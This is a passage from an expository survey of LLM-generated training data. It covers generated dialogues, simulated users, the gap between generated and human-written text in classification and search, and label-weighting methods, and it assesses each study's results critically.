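The method can also fail badly. Feng and colleagues trained retrievers on one language at a time and tested them on the other languages of MIRACL, the multilingual search benchmark. Weighting raised the average score from 0.565 to 0.627 after training on Korean, but lowered it from 0.601 to 0.249 after training on French. They suspect the cause is the French list of common words, which includes question words such as "comment" and "pourquoi". Leaving those out lowers most counts by only one, which hardly seems enough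 to explain so large a drop, especially as the score on French also fell, from 0.658 to 0.492.

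## Generated dialogues

Every turn of a generated dialogue has to fit the turns before it, whereas a film review or a search query stands alone. A speaker who mentions her sister in the second turn can't say she is an only child in the sixth. The speakers also have to know different things. A hotel guest knows her budget and the receptionist knows which rooms are free, but a model that writes both parts has both pieces of information from the start. Labelling is harder too. If the data include a record of what the guest wants, the correct record after each turn depends on the whole conversation so far.

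Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Is this the real life?*, tested what happens when one model is given every character's private goal. In one scene, Naomi has driven for five hours and wants her friend Lena to take over, while Lena wants to rest. When GPT-3.5 was given both goals and wrote the whole script, Lena asked whether Naomi was tired and suggested finding a place to stop. When two copies of GPT-3.5 each played one friend and were given only that friend's goal, the conversation was wordier and more repetitive.

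Human raters found the scripts more natural than dialogues in which each character was played separately. In bargaining scenes, the scripts always ended in a deal, while separate players tended to walk away when a deal looked unlikely. Zhou and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 on 1,252 scripts, but the training helped only a little when the model had to play one character without knowing the other's goal. Dialogues that read well can therefore be poor training data for a system that will talk to strangers.

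### SODA: from a fact to a conversation

SODA is a set of 1.5 million everyday conversations, all written in this way by a single model. Kim, Hessel and colleagues (2022), in *SODA*, used text-davinci-002, a model from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family. Each conversation starts from a fact about social life, taken from a large collection of such facts called Atomic10x:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Pick a fact | To move a step closer to a goal, a person needs to take the first step |
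| Insert a name with a template | "Madeleine took the first step. Madeleine moves a step closer to the goal." |
| GPT-3.5 turns this into a short story | Madeleine takes the first step towards her goal and, with her coach's encouragement, gets closer to it |
| GPT-3.5 names the other speaker | Her coach |
| GPT-3.5 writes the conversation | Madeleine worries that she is progressing too slowly, and the coach replies that she has come a long way but has more work to do |

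Like the random attributes in AttrPrompt, the fact gives each call a different starting point. For comparison, Kim and colleagues generated 100 conversations by asking only for a long conversation between two people. These had less varied vocabulary than SODA's (63.1 versus 68.0 on one measure), and raters found them less specific and less interesting.

GPT-3.5 wrote 2.2 million conversations at about 2 cents each, or roughly 44,000 USD in total. Several filters then cut them down to 1,486,896:

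| Reason for removal | Share |
|---|---|
| Repetition, missing speaker names and similar errors | 6.3% |
| Fewer than 4 or more than 20 turns | 5.7% |
| More than two speakers | 11.3% |
| A speaker who is not human, such as a dog or a broomstick | 5.6% |
| A crime, an emergency or another situation that calls for intervention | 4.3% |
| Violent, hateful or sexually explicit content | about 1% |
| The main event of the fact is missing | about 5% |

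For the last filter, GPT-3.5 judged whether the event occurred in the story and conversation. Kim and colleagues report that 97% of its "yes" answers were right, but "yes" was the right answer for almost every pair. They also had people judge 100 pairs, and the published scores imply that GPT-3.5 accepted all three pairs that people rejected and rejected three that people accepted. These results give no evidence that the filter works, although they include only three pairs that it should have removed. Any pairs it wrongly kept probably did little harm, because the fact is not a label. The task model learns to write the next turn, and it can still learn this from a conversation that has drifted away from its fact.

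### Better than human dialogue?

Raters compared 300 SODA conversations with 300 from each of two human-written sets, DailyDialog and BlendedSkillTalk. They preferred SODA on all six criteria, including natural flow. Every difference was significant except the one between SODA and BlendedSkillTalk in how closely replies depended on earlier turns. However, the raters often disagreed, and their agreement was only 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

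The human-written datasets also set a low standard for comparison. DailyDialog comes from websites for people learning English, and BlendedSkillTalk from paid workers who had to display skills such as empathy. Neither contains recordings of everyday conversation, which researchers can rarely obtain because of privacy. The comparison shows that GPT-3.5 writes more convincing conversations than these two groups of writers do, but not how close its conversations come to real ones.

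In *Soda-Eval*, Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie (2024) checked 100 SODA dialogues for faults. They found none in 71% of the replies, but 14% contradicted or ignored something already said, 12% lacked common sense and 8% were repetitive. In one dialogue, Yasmine fears that she won't find a new job that pays as much as her current one, then complains that her current job doesn't pay well. If faults occurred independently in each reply, about 9% (0.71⁷) of seven-reply dialogues would have none. The true share is likely to be higher because faults probably cluster in the same dialogues.

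To reduce bias, Kim and colleagues replaced the names in the finished conversations with random ones from a more varied list. Mendonça and colleagues point out that the pronouns stayed the same, so some names and pronouns no longer match as a reader would expect.

### COSMO, the model trained on SODA

COSMO is a version of T5 that writes the next turn of a conversation. Its input is the short story, an instruction about which role to play and the conversation so far. During training, the story was left out 30% of the time and the instruction 50% of the time, so that COSMO could also write replies without them. The training data included ProsocialDialog, a smaller dataset written by people and a language model together, to teach COSMO to object to harmful remarks.

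Three raters at a time then chose between two replies to the same conversation. The table shows how often they preferred COSMO's overall:

| COSMO version | Opponent | Conversations from | COSMO preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | GODEL | DailyDialog | 86% |
| 3B | BlenderBot 3B | DailyDialog | 72% |
| 3B | Koala 7B | DailyDialog | 71% |
| 3B | Vicuna 7B | DailyDialog | 58% |
| 3B | The original human-written reply | DailyDialog | 55% |
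| 3B | BlenderBot 3B | BlendedSkillTalk | 64% |
| 11B | GPT-3.5, the generator | SODA | 53% |
| 11B | ChatGPT | SODA | 50% |

COSMO beat BlenderBot on BlendedSkillTalk, a dataset that BlenderBot had trained on and COSMO had not. This is good evidence that COSMO handles unfamiliar conversations. COSMO and ChatGPT tied but differed in style. Raters found ChatGPT's replies more specific 70% of the time but less natural 61% of the time.

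COSMO's win over human replies is again partly due to DailyDialog. In one of its conversations, a speaker asks how the other manages to eat only fruit, vegetables and chicken. The original reply, "Actually, fruits and veggies are really good for you", doesn't answer the question. COSMO replied that it varies its diet to avoid getting sick of the same food.

The models compared with COSMO differ from it in size, architecture and training as well as in data. Kim and colleagues did not train the same T5 model on human-written conversations alone, so it is unclear how much of COSMO's advantage comes from SODA. Raters also judged single replies, so their ratings do not measure whether COSMO stays consistent over a long conversation.

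### Follow-up questions for search

A conversational retriever receives a user's earlier questions along with the new one, so it has to learn from whole conversations. For example, someone who has asked a search assistant about Palazzo Primoli, a building in Rome, might then ask "What year was it donated?" An ordinary retriever, which receives only the new question, can do little with it because nothing in the question identifies the building.

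*CONVERSER* (Huang, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) extended the few-shot prompts of InPars and Promptagator to such conversations. It generated questions with LLaMA-13B, an open model not trained to follow instructions. The prompt for OR-QuAC, a set of conversations whose questions are answered from Wikipedia, contained six example conversations, each with the passage that answers its last question. LLaMA then received a new passage and wrote one question at a time, and the program added each question to the prompt before LLaMA wrote the next.

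The opening question has to make sense on its own, so the prompt for it contained only the opening questions of the examples. At later turns, the program sometimes replaced the passage with a related one, since real users change subjects. Finally, the questions went through a round-trip filter like Promptagator's.

The task model was a dense retriever built from BERT. The scores on OR-QuAC are MRR@5, which is like MRR@10 but counts only the top five results, times 100:

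| Training data | Questions | MRR@5 |
|---|---|---|
| Human conversations | 31,000 | 50.5 |
| CONVERSER, all the data | 427,000 generated | 49.6 |
| CONVERSER, same amount as human data | 31,000 | 46.8 |
| The same, without passage switching | 31,000 | 45.6 |
| The same, without the round-trip filter | 31,000 | 45.2 |
| The same, without a separate prompt for the opening question | 31,000 | 45.1 |
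| The same, with one example conversation instead of six | 31,000 | 42.1 |

Generated conversations were nearly as good as human ones for training, but only with up to 14 times as many questions. With datasets of equal size, models trained on the generated conversations scored almost 4 points lower. Giving LLaMA six examples instead of one mattered more than any other part of the method. When it had only one example, it imitated it closely and wrote a series of similar questions.

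On CAsT-19, another test of conversational search, CONVERSER scored 21.4 (nDCG@3, times 100) and the retriever trained on human data from OR-QuAC scored 19.1. However, CONVERSER's training data used examples and passages from CAsT-19 itself, and the test had only 15 conversations.

The generated questions about Palazzo Primoli show one remaining weakness. The last question asks about "the Count's maternal grandparents", although no earlier question mentions a count. LLaMA generated the question from a passage that mentions him. A real user could have learned of him from an answer, but CONVERSER generates only questions, so nothing in the conversation explains how the user knows about him.

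### Booking: the record comes first

A system that books hotels or trains must keep a record of what the user wants. If a user asks for a cheap hotel in the north, the record is "price: cheap, area: north". If the user then says, "Actually, make it the centre", the area changes and the price stays. Dialogue state tracking is the task of updating this record after every turn. The usual score is joint goal accuracy, the share of turns at which every entry in the record is right, so errors in the training labels can lower it sharply.

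*SynthDST* (Kulkarni, Tseng and colleagues, 2024) determines the record before generating any text. A program picks what the system and the user do in one exchange from a table of plausible combinations. After the system has recommended a hotel, for example, the user may choose it, change a request or ask for more information. The program then draws the details at random and works out the new record. It fills in simple templates to produce sentences such as "The hotel area should be north", and GPT-3.5 rephrases them in more natural language.

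At first, GPT-3.5 rephrased the system's and the user's sentences in one call. It invented details, skipped a speaker or moved information from one speaker to the other. If the user's request for the north moves into the system's sentence, the text no longer shows that the user asked for it, and the record is wrong. GPT-3.5 still mixed the two sentences when it rephrased the system's first and then the user's, with the system's new sentence in the prompt. The errors largely stopped when each call contained only one sentence.

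*SynthDST* does not train a task model. Its program finds generated examples similar to the current exchange and puts them in a prompt for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which updates the record. The tests use MultiWOZ, a set of over 10,000 dialogues between people playing customers and booking agents. The table gives joint goal accuracy in percent:

| Examples available for the prompt | MultiWOZ 2.1 | MultiWOZ 2.4 |
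|---|---|---|
| None | 39.9 | 45.6 |
| 549 generated | 45.8 | 51.0 |
| 5,495 generated | 45.4 | 50.9 |
| 1% of the human data | 45.0 | 52.1 |
| All the human data | 46.0 | 55.2 |

On version 2.4, which has corrected test labels, models trained on generated data score more than 4 points lower than models trained on human data. This result is more reliable than the one Kulkarni and colleagues emphasise, in which generated data give nearly 98% of the accuracy of human data on version 2.1.

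Using ten times as many generated examples brought no improvement. Kulkarni and colleagues suspect that the retriever sometimes picks irrelevant examples. But more human examples did improve results with the same retriever on version 2.4, so the generated ones may be too similar to one another. They all come from two to four templates for each of 22 kinds of sentence. Most of the gain came from the templates, which raised accuracy on version 2.1 by nearly 4 points without any rephrasing by GPT-3.5. Rephrasing added about 2 points.

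A data set the size of MultiWOZ costs about 40 USD to generate in this way, compared with about 30,000 USD for the original. But the program draws details independently, so a user looking for a sports attraction may end up with a museum. Another method, *Plan, Generate and Complicate* (2024), also starts from the record but has the model write out the user's goal before the dialogue. Without this step, the generator wrote agents who already knew what the user would ask for.

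In *STREAM* (2026), replacing half of a state tracker's 2,000 existing training dialogues with generated ones raised its joint goal accuracy from 93.9% to 96.7% on car-related dialogues but lowered it from 97.7% to 96.0% on hotel dialogues.

### Simulated users are too easy to serve

Instead of writing a dialogue in advance, a language model can play the user while the system under development answers. Developers use such simulated users both to test systems and to produce conversations for training them. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 of them with 451 people. All of them brought the same 165 airline and shopping problems to the same customer-service agent. These are some of the differences between the people and GPT-4o:

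| Share of the user's turns that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| are short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| contain polite wording | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| switch to a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated users also tended to give their name, email address and order number at once, while people began with something like "Hi, I need help with a return". When the agent made mistakes, people complained, while simulated users politely tried something else. The agent solved 63.6% of the problems for people and a higher share for most of the general-purpose simulated users, up to 77.8%.

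The people in this study were paid to play customers and had no money at stake, so real customers may differ from simulated ones even more. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found a similar gap in politeness, with polite wording in 39.2% of simulated turns and 19.9% of human ones. It found no clear difference in length. In conversational search, by contrast, *AutoSim* (2026) measured 37.5 words per simulated message and 12.8 per real one.

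Real conversations are also less orderly than a quality filter would allow. In *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (2026), a language model rated human conversations 5.2 out of 10 for consistency and 5.7 for cooperation. People often left their intentions unclear, answered only part of a question, went off topic or repeated themselves. Removing all such turns from generated data makes the dialogues less like the ones the system will have to handle.

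### What a cooperative user teaches an assistant

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same 3-billion-parameter assistant with different simulated users. After each conversation, two language models scored the assistant, and training made high-scoring behaviour more likely. All the simulated users were based on the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Some were only instructed to play a user, while one was trained on messages real people sent to chatbots.

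The assistants then continued 1,024 real conversations, and language models checked each reply against a list of requirements:

| Simulated user in training | Requirements met |
|---|---|
| None (the original assistant) | 51.1% |
| Plays a user | 53.6% |
| Plays a user after a real opening message | 56.6% |
| Plays a user with a given character, such as an impatient one | 57.7% |
| Trained on real users' messages | 61.5% |

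Even a model with 32 billion parameters did not play the user significantly better than a smaller one. The larger model did help when it was trained on real messages, and the assistant then met 64.8% of the requirements.

In a separate test, 283 people worked on a piece of writing with two assistants side by side and chose the better reply at each turn. The assistant trained with the plain role-player won 51% of comparisons with the original assistant, which is no better than chance. The assistant trained with the more realistic user won 58% of comparisons with the original and 57% with the one trained with the role-player.

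When the plain role-player acted as the user, the assistant trained with it scored 88.5 out of 100, up from 68.5 before training, and the other assistant scored 88.7. With the more realistic user, the scores were 72.9 and 82.5. A developer who tested only with the plain role-player would have missed this difference. The first assistant had learned to serve a user who always explains clearly what they want. The difference between the assistants was largest for creative writing and was not significant for mathematics and programming, where a reply is mostly right or wrong regardless of the user.

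A model trained on real messages can still be a poor simulated user. In the customer-service study by Zhou and colleagues, UserLM-8B, which was trained this way, resembled people less than most general-purpose models did and sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. The researchers attribute this to its difficulty in following complex instructions. Simulating a customer who is pursuing a particular refund depends more on following instructions than simulating someone who is chatting freely about a blog post.

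Prompting alone has so far done little to make generated dialogue more like human dialogue. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini a prompt describing the human habits they had found. Some habits became more realistic, but the model's overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. *AutoSim* reports that a classifier could still easily tell simulated search sessions from real ones after every change to the prompt, including adding real messages as examples. In *Synthetic Child-Adult Interactions Are Not Developmentally Plausible* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model with some training on real transcripts came much closer to natural speech than a far larger model that was only prompted.

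Less realistic dialogues can still be useful when real ones are scarce. In *Decoupling Patient Personas and Clinical Workflows* (2026), medical experts scored generated doctor-patient dialogues 7.5 to 8.5 out of 10 and real ones 9.7 to 10, but training on the generated ones still improved most of the models tested. Developers can also simulate difficult users. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) describes simulated users who are impatient, digress, leave sentences unfinished or ask for services that don't exist, and leading agents did markedly worse with them. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains its simulated users on 13 kinds of difficult behaviour, and they remained cooperative when the scenario called for none of these.

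## Generated text compared with what people write

Simulated customers are more polite than real ones and state all their details at once. Single texts generated on request also differ from what people write, and this difference hurts a classifier's performance far more on some tasks than on others. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Text Classification*, suspected that the harm depends on how subjective the task is. A few keywords are often enough to sort a news article into world news, sports or science, but people disagree about whether a sentence is funny.

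Li and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 3,000 texts per label for ten tasks. In the zero-shot prompt, they gave the model a role, such as film critic, and asked for a text with a certain label and length. At regular intervals, they also asked for something more diverse. In the few-shot prompt, they added a few randomly chosen real examples and told the model to imitate them without rewriting them. They then trained BERT and RoBERTa on either the generated texts or an equal number of real ones.

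To rank the tasks by subjectivity, they showed 54 crowd workers ten pairs of tasks each and asked which task in the pair was more objective. This gave 540 judgements, an average of 12 for each of the 45 possible pairs. The majority choices determined the order, and tasks counted as tied if the choices went in a circle. The table starts with the most objective task and gives BERT's accuracy in percent:

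| Task | Human data | Generated, zero-shot | Generated, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 95.3 | 89.3 | 91.6 |
| How two names in a sentence are related | 98.6 | 92.7 | 96.4 |
| Film reviews | 87.6 | 81.5 | 81.2 |
| Spam text messages | 98.8 | 95.1 | 94.8 |
| Emotions in Reddit comments | 94.6 | 74.4 | 82.0 |
| Irony in tweets | 73.9 | 63.6 | 81.9 |
| Emotions in tweets | 81.1 | 64.5 | 69.1 |
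| Sarcastic headlines | 90.3 | 51.2 | 64.8 |
| Sentiment of financial news | 84.6 | 60.7 | 74.2 |
| Humour | 97.0 | 61.7 | 87.0 |

With zero-shot data, BERT lost an average of 5.4 points on the first four tasks and 24.2 on the other six. With few-shot data, the losses were 4.1 and 10.4 points. Changing the generator made little difference. Zero-shot texts from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 led to an F1 score of 57.2 on humour, compared with 56.0 for texts from GPT-3.5 Turbo.

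### Texts that people disagree about

Even an objective task has some doubtful examples. Li and colleagues therefore had at least three crowd workers label each of 50 test texts per category, and measured how far they agreed:

agreement = workers who chose the most common label / all workers who labelled the text

Li and colleagues measured the accuracy of the zero-shot classifiers on texts where agreement among workers was above a threshold, then raised the threshold step by step. If five of seven workers called a sentence funny, for example, the agreement was 5/7 = 0.71. On eight of the ten tasks, accuracy rose with agreement, and the rank correlation was often above 0.85.

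This design tends to produce high correlations because the sets of texts overlap, with every text above 0.9 agreement also in the set above 0.8. The comparison with classifiers trained on human data is more informative. Their accuracy also rose with agreement on most tasks, but less steeply. Texts with low agreement are harder for any classifier, and training on generated texts seems to add to the difficulty.

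### Is subjectivity really the cause?

The humour results are odd because BERT matched 97% of the labels after training on human data, yet the crowd workers agreed little more than they would by chance. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.06, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. No classifier could predict the labels so well if they depended mainly on taste.

The 39-point loss on sarcastic headlines is probably due in part to where the real headlines came from. Every sarcastic headline is from *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper, and every serious one is from *HuffPost*, so a classifier trained on them can score 90% by learning the two house styles, whether or not it recognises sarcasm. A language model that writes both kinds of headline in its own style can't teach a classifier those house styles. This distribution mismatch has nothing to do with subjectivity, and the same may be true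 of humour. For headlines and financial news, Li and colleagues themselves suggest that GPT-3.5 Turbo lacked knowledge of politics and financial terms.

They also found that the real texts were the most varied and the zero-shot texts the least. One of their measures was the average distance from each text to its nearest neighbour, which is small when a dataset contains many near-copies. By this measure, the drop in variety from real to zero-shot texts was significantly larger for the six subjective tasks. A generator would produce this result if it wrote only a few kinds of joke, or if it wrote every joke in the same style.

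The examples in the few-shot prompts came from a pool of 10% of the real training data. For humour, that would be 16,000 texts, more than the 6,000 that GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote. Training BERT directly on the pool gave 94.7% on humour, compared with 87.0% for the generated texts. The pool alone gave better results on seven of the ten tasks.

Adding the generated texts to the pool raised accuracy on four tasks: irony (by 13.3 points), emotions in tweets (6.0), film reviews (1.5) and financial news (1.2). Three of the four had pools of only about 300 examples. A developer who already has thousands of labelled jokes is better off training on those than on generated text.

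### Sarcasm on request

A language model asked for a sarcastic tweet tends to choose obvious signals of sarcasm. It has no photo or real event to respond to, so it has to invent the occasion and make the sarcasm recognisable in the same sentence. A person who posts "Lovely service, as always" under a photo of an empty plate doesn't have to signal the sarcasm in the text, which could be read as praise without the photo.

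*Generating Faithful Synthetic Data with Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro et al., 2023) compared hundreds of sarcastic texts written by ChatGPT with real tweets that their own writers had identified as sarcastic. ChatGPT's texts covered few topics and often began with "Oh" or "Wow". They contained little understatement, satire or other less obvious sarcasm, and they were better written than the real tweets. A classifier trained to tell real from generated text labelled only 4% of ChatGPT's texts as real, compared with 95% of the real tweets.

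Generated text is also more polished than what people write in other informal genres. *My life is miserable, have to sign 500 autographs everyday* (2024), a study of boasts disguised as complaints, found that generated examples lacked some of the swear words and stretched spellings, such as "sooooo", that people use.

Veselovsky and colleagues then tried to make the texts more realistic. They trained a small classifier on each version and tested it on real tweets. F1 here is the average for the two classes:

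| Training data | Taken for real | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 4% | 0.48 |
| Prompt with a real tweet to imitate | 13% | 0.55 |
| Prompt with a real tweet to rewrite | 15% | 0.55 |
| Real tweet plus a list of kinds of sarcasm | 20% | 0.51 |
| Real tweet, then a filter that removes recognisably generated texts | 56% | 0.26 |
| Real tweets with human labels | 95% | 0.60 |

Putting a real tweet in the prompt helped most, probably because it supplies a topic and an occasion. The list of kinds of sarcasm made the texts more realistic but the classifier worse. Veselovsky and colleagues suspect that the list led to as many examples of rare kinds as of common ones. AttrPrompt similarly gives every continent an equal share of the news.

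Filtering produced the most realistic texts but by far the worst classifier. The classifier's accuracy was 27%, about what it would get by calling nearly every tweet sarcastic. The filter may have removed most of one class, which would leave realistic texts but a useless training set. Even human data gave an F1 of only 0.60, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

Irony in tweets is a puzzling exception in the experiments of Li and colleagues, because models trained on few-shot data scored 8 points higher than models trained on human data. Models trained on zero-shot data scored 10 points lower than those trained on human data, so the real examples in the prompt must have made the difference. Li and colleagues suggest that language models are good at creative writing with few formal rules, but that doesn't explain the poor zero-shot result. Perhaps the generated tweets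 contain clearer irony and are easier to learn from than real ones whose context is missing. This can't be the whole explanation, because the test tweets lack their context too.

### Cyberbullying: new labels or new texts

Classifiers for cyberbullying need training data that are hard to collect. The messages are private, many of the writers are children, and annotators have to read distressing material. A language model can help by labelling real messages or by writing the messages as well. Kazemi, Natarajan Kalaivendan and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic vs. Gold*, compared the two:

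| Training data | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Authentic messages, human labels | 81.5 |
| Authentic messages, labels from a language model | 79.1 |
| Generated messages | 75.8 |

Replacing the human labels lowered the score by 2.4 points, and replacing the messages as well lowered it by another 3.3. Developers who have real messages should therefore keep them and have the language model label them. This removes the need for human annotators, but only generated messages avoid the privacy problem.

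Accuracy makes all three classifiers look better than they are because so many messages are harmless. A classifier trained on GPT-4o's messages was barely more accurate than one that always answers "no harm". The messages described as authentic come from role-play, so they are not fully authentic.

Some of the same researchers later examined how generated bullying differs from the role-played kind. Kazemi, Qadeer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?*, took ten WhatsApp chats in which teenagers had played bullies, victims and their supporters. They compared these with 40 chats from each of three language models, which had written all the roles for the same four scenarios. A GPT model classified the messages:

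| Share of messages | Teenagers | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | Grok-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullies: humorous | 13.3% | 10.7% | 5.6% | 3.1% |
| Victim's supporters: humorous | 5.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Victim's supporters: defending or apologising | 24.7% | 71.0% | 80.7% | 99.1% |

In the generated chats, almost nobody joked except the bullies and their friends. A classifier trained on these chats could learn that joking is a sign of bullying and flag a friend who is trying to cheer up the victim. Grok's bullies swore more than four times as much as the bullies in the teenagers' chats, while GPT-4o's characters hardly swore at all. The prompt had asked for cyberbullying, but three raters recognised it in only two thirds of GPT-4o's excerpts, compared with all excerpts from the other sources.

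The raters did not notice most of these differences. They scored Llama's chats 4.36 out of 5 for realism and the teenagers' 4.38. Reading a sample of generated data is therefore a weak check for distribution mismatch, because each chat can be plausible even when the collection has the wrong proportions.

### Weighting generated texts with a few hundred real ones

Researchers can use a small real dataset as a standard for judging generated data. In *Not All LLM-Generated Data Are Equal*, Kuo, Liao and colleagues (2024) used 200 to 400 real examples to decide how much each generated example should count in training. They based their prompts for irony and financial news on those of Li and colleagues, and included eight real examples in each prompt.

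They train one BERT model on the real examples and another on the generated ones. Each model then estimates the probability of a generated text's label, and the weight is the ratio of the two:

w = P(label | text) / Q(label | text)

P comes from the model trained on real data, and Q from the one trained on generated data. Here are three invented tweets that a generator has labelled ironic:

| Tweet | P | Q | Weight |
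|---|---|---|---|
| Oh wow, another Monday | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| My train is late again | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Perfect day for a burst pipe | 0.70 | 0.40 | 1.75 |

The tweet about the train gets a low weight because it is probably mislabelled. The tweet about the pipe gets the highest weight because its label is plausible judging by real tweets but hard to predict from the other generated tweets, which suggests that it adds something new.

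The ratio comes from importance sampling, a method for estimating an average over one distribution from samples of another. The average weighted loss on the generated data is:

Σ Q(text) × Σ Q(label | text) × [P(label | text) / Q(label | text)] × loss = Σ Q(text) × Σ P(label | text) × loss

The weight cancels the generator's label distribution, Q(label | text), and replaces it with the real one. Kuo and colleagues also tested a dynamic version that replaces Q in the weight with the current prediction of the classifier being trained, which avoids training a separate model on the generated data.

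The table gives accuracy in percent. The third task is to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing.

| Training data | Financial news | Irony in tweets | Same meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 to 400 real examples | 78.1 | 62.5 | 73.2 |
| Generated, unweighted | 77.4 | 76.9 | 72.0 |
| Generated, SunGen's weights | 80.5 | 79.0 | 71.7 |
| Generated, weighted by the ratio | 82.1 | 81.9 | 75.8 |
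| Generated, dynamic version | 82.7 | 78.4 | 75.8 |
| Full real training set | 84.7 | 68.8 | 80.9 |

The ratio added 4 to 5 points on each task. It even helped with irony, where the model that supplied P was right only 62.5% of the time. Generated tweets also worked better than real ones for irony, as they had for Li and colleagues, and neither result has an obvious explanation.

The main results lack an important comparison with a classifier trained on the generated examples and then on the same few hundred real ones. A final round of training on real examples helped in Panahi and colleagues' Farsi experiments. Without this comparison, it is unclear whether a small real dataset is more useful for calculating weights or for training.

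The method also corrects only the mismatch in labels. Q(text) stays in the formula, so the classifier still trains on the texts that the generator tends to write. Kuo and colleagues assume that a good prompt makes these texts resemble real ones, but with a plain prompt ChatGPT's sarcastic tweets were easy to recognise as generated. The tweet that begins "Oh wow" keeps almost its full weight because its label is right, even if many others begin the same way.

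### What students ask and what a model asks for them

In search, the mismatch can be measured without labels by comparing generated questions with those people ask. Kucia and Gawlik (2026) did this in *Beyond Benchmark Scores* for a chatbot at a mathematics and computer science faculty in Warsaw. The chatbot retrieves pages from the faculty's website and documents to answer students' questions.

Google's Gemini Notebook, with its default settings, generated 1,851 questions from these pages. Kucia and Gawlik also asked students which questions about their studies they had recently needed answered, and 89 of them supplied 322 different questions. One generated question was "What administrative conditions must a student meet to register for the next semester?" Students wrote "Session end date?" or just "Timetable?"

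| | Generated | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,851 | 322 |
| Average length in words | 15.7 | 6.8 |
| Different source pages | 165 | 53 |
| Share of the three most requested pages | 15.1% | 44.4% |
| Questions about class schedules | 8.3% | 27.0% |
| Questions about internships | 9.7% | 2.2% |
| Questions that no single static page answers | 0% | 49% |

The figures for source pages cover only the 165 student questions that a static page could answer. (The generated questions also come from 165 pages, by coincidence.) The raw page counts exaggerate the difference, because 1,851 generated questions can draw on more pages than 165 student questions can. The concentration of student questions on a few pages is better evidence of a difference. The academic calendar alone answers a quarter of them.

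The other 157 student questions were too ambiguous to assign to one page, or needed personal details or live data that the collection did not contain. More than half of the questions about class schedules, the most common subject, were among these. A generator that writes each question from a page will not normally produce such questions, because it starts with the page and writes a question to fit it.

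### The generated questions favoured a slower system

Kucia and Gawlik tested three retrieval systems, all with the same embedding model. Two were purely dense and ran on different database software, Chroma and Qdrant. The third was a hybrid that added BM25's word matching to the dense search in Qdrant. The hit rate is the share of questions for which the right page was among the top five results:

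| System | Generated questions | Student questions | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, Chroma | 0.820 | 0.527 | 0.33 |
| Dense, Qdrant | 0.849 | 0.545 | 1.57 |
| Hybrid, Qdrant | 0.896 | 0.527 | 2.70 |

A developer who tested only on the generated questions would choose the hybrid search, which beat the dense search in the same software by almost 5 points. On the students' questions, the hybrid did no better than the dense search and took 1.7 times as long. BM25 helps when a long question repeats words from the page it was written from, but a student's question like "Timetable?" has only one word to match.

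The three systems are best treated as equally good on real student questions, differing only in speed. Kucia and Gawlik write that the ranking reverses on these questions, but the scores of 0.545 and 0.527 correspond to 90 and 87 correct answers out of 165, a difference too small to support that claim. The hybrid took eight times as long as the fastest system, but about half of the extra time came from the change of database software, not from BM25.

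The smaller number of student questions does not explain their lower hit rates. Kucia and Gawlik drew 1,000 random sets of 165 generated questions, and the hybrid's hit rate never fell below 0.824. The choice of subjects does not fully explain the difference either, because student questions had lower hit rates in six of the seven largest shared categories. The exception was class schedules, where a short keyword leads straight to the main page.

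A system that ignores the question and always returns the five most requested pages would score 0.545 on the student questions, the same as the best retriever, and 0.233 on the generated questions. This fixed list has an unfair advantage, because its pages are chosen using the students' own questions. It also fails everyone who needs a less popular page, whereas a retriever can find some of those pages. Still, when questions are concentrated on so few pages, a hit rate of 0.545 is little evidence of how well a retriever matches questions to pages.

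If the 157 questions without a page count as failures, the best system found the right page for 90 of 322 questions, or 28%. Better retrieval would not help with most of the others. For those, the chatbot needs access to live timetables, a way to ask what the student means, or the ability to say that it can't answer.

### From test questions to training questions

Kucia and Gawlik used the generated questions only for testing, so their study doesn't measure how much such questions harm training. But InPars and Promptagator train retrievers on questions made in much the same way, from one document at a time. Training a retriever on the 1,851 questions would give it few examples of short keyword searches.

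Some of the differences in the table would matter more than others. Spreading the questions over all the pages makes a test worse at predicting average performance, but it may help in training, since a retriever should also be able to find rarely requested pages. Differences in length and wording are more likely to do harm, as the more elaborate InPars questions did on MS MARCO.

It is easy to prompt a model for short questions, as SYNTRA did for financial searches, but round-trip filtering would probably discard "Timetable?" because several of the faculty's pages fit it. Half of the questions the students asked had no answer. A generated training set pairs every question with an answer, so it contains no examples from which a system could learn to recognise unanswerable questions.

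The study covers one faculty and one generator with default settings. A prompt that asked for short student questions might have narrowed the gap. The student questions come from a survey rather than usage logs, and Kucia and Gawlik point out that people may write more briefly in a survey than to a chatbot. They also note that several questions from the same student are not independent. Two annotators split the questions between them and reviewed only the unclear ones together, so the study does not measure how often they would have disagreed about the right page.

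Kucia and Gawlik recommend collecting 50 to 100 real questions before releasing such a system. With 50 answerable questions and a hit rate near 0.5, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) = 0.14). A sample of that size is enough to detect a 30-point drop from generated to real questions, but not to choose between two retrievers whose hit rates differ by 2 points.
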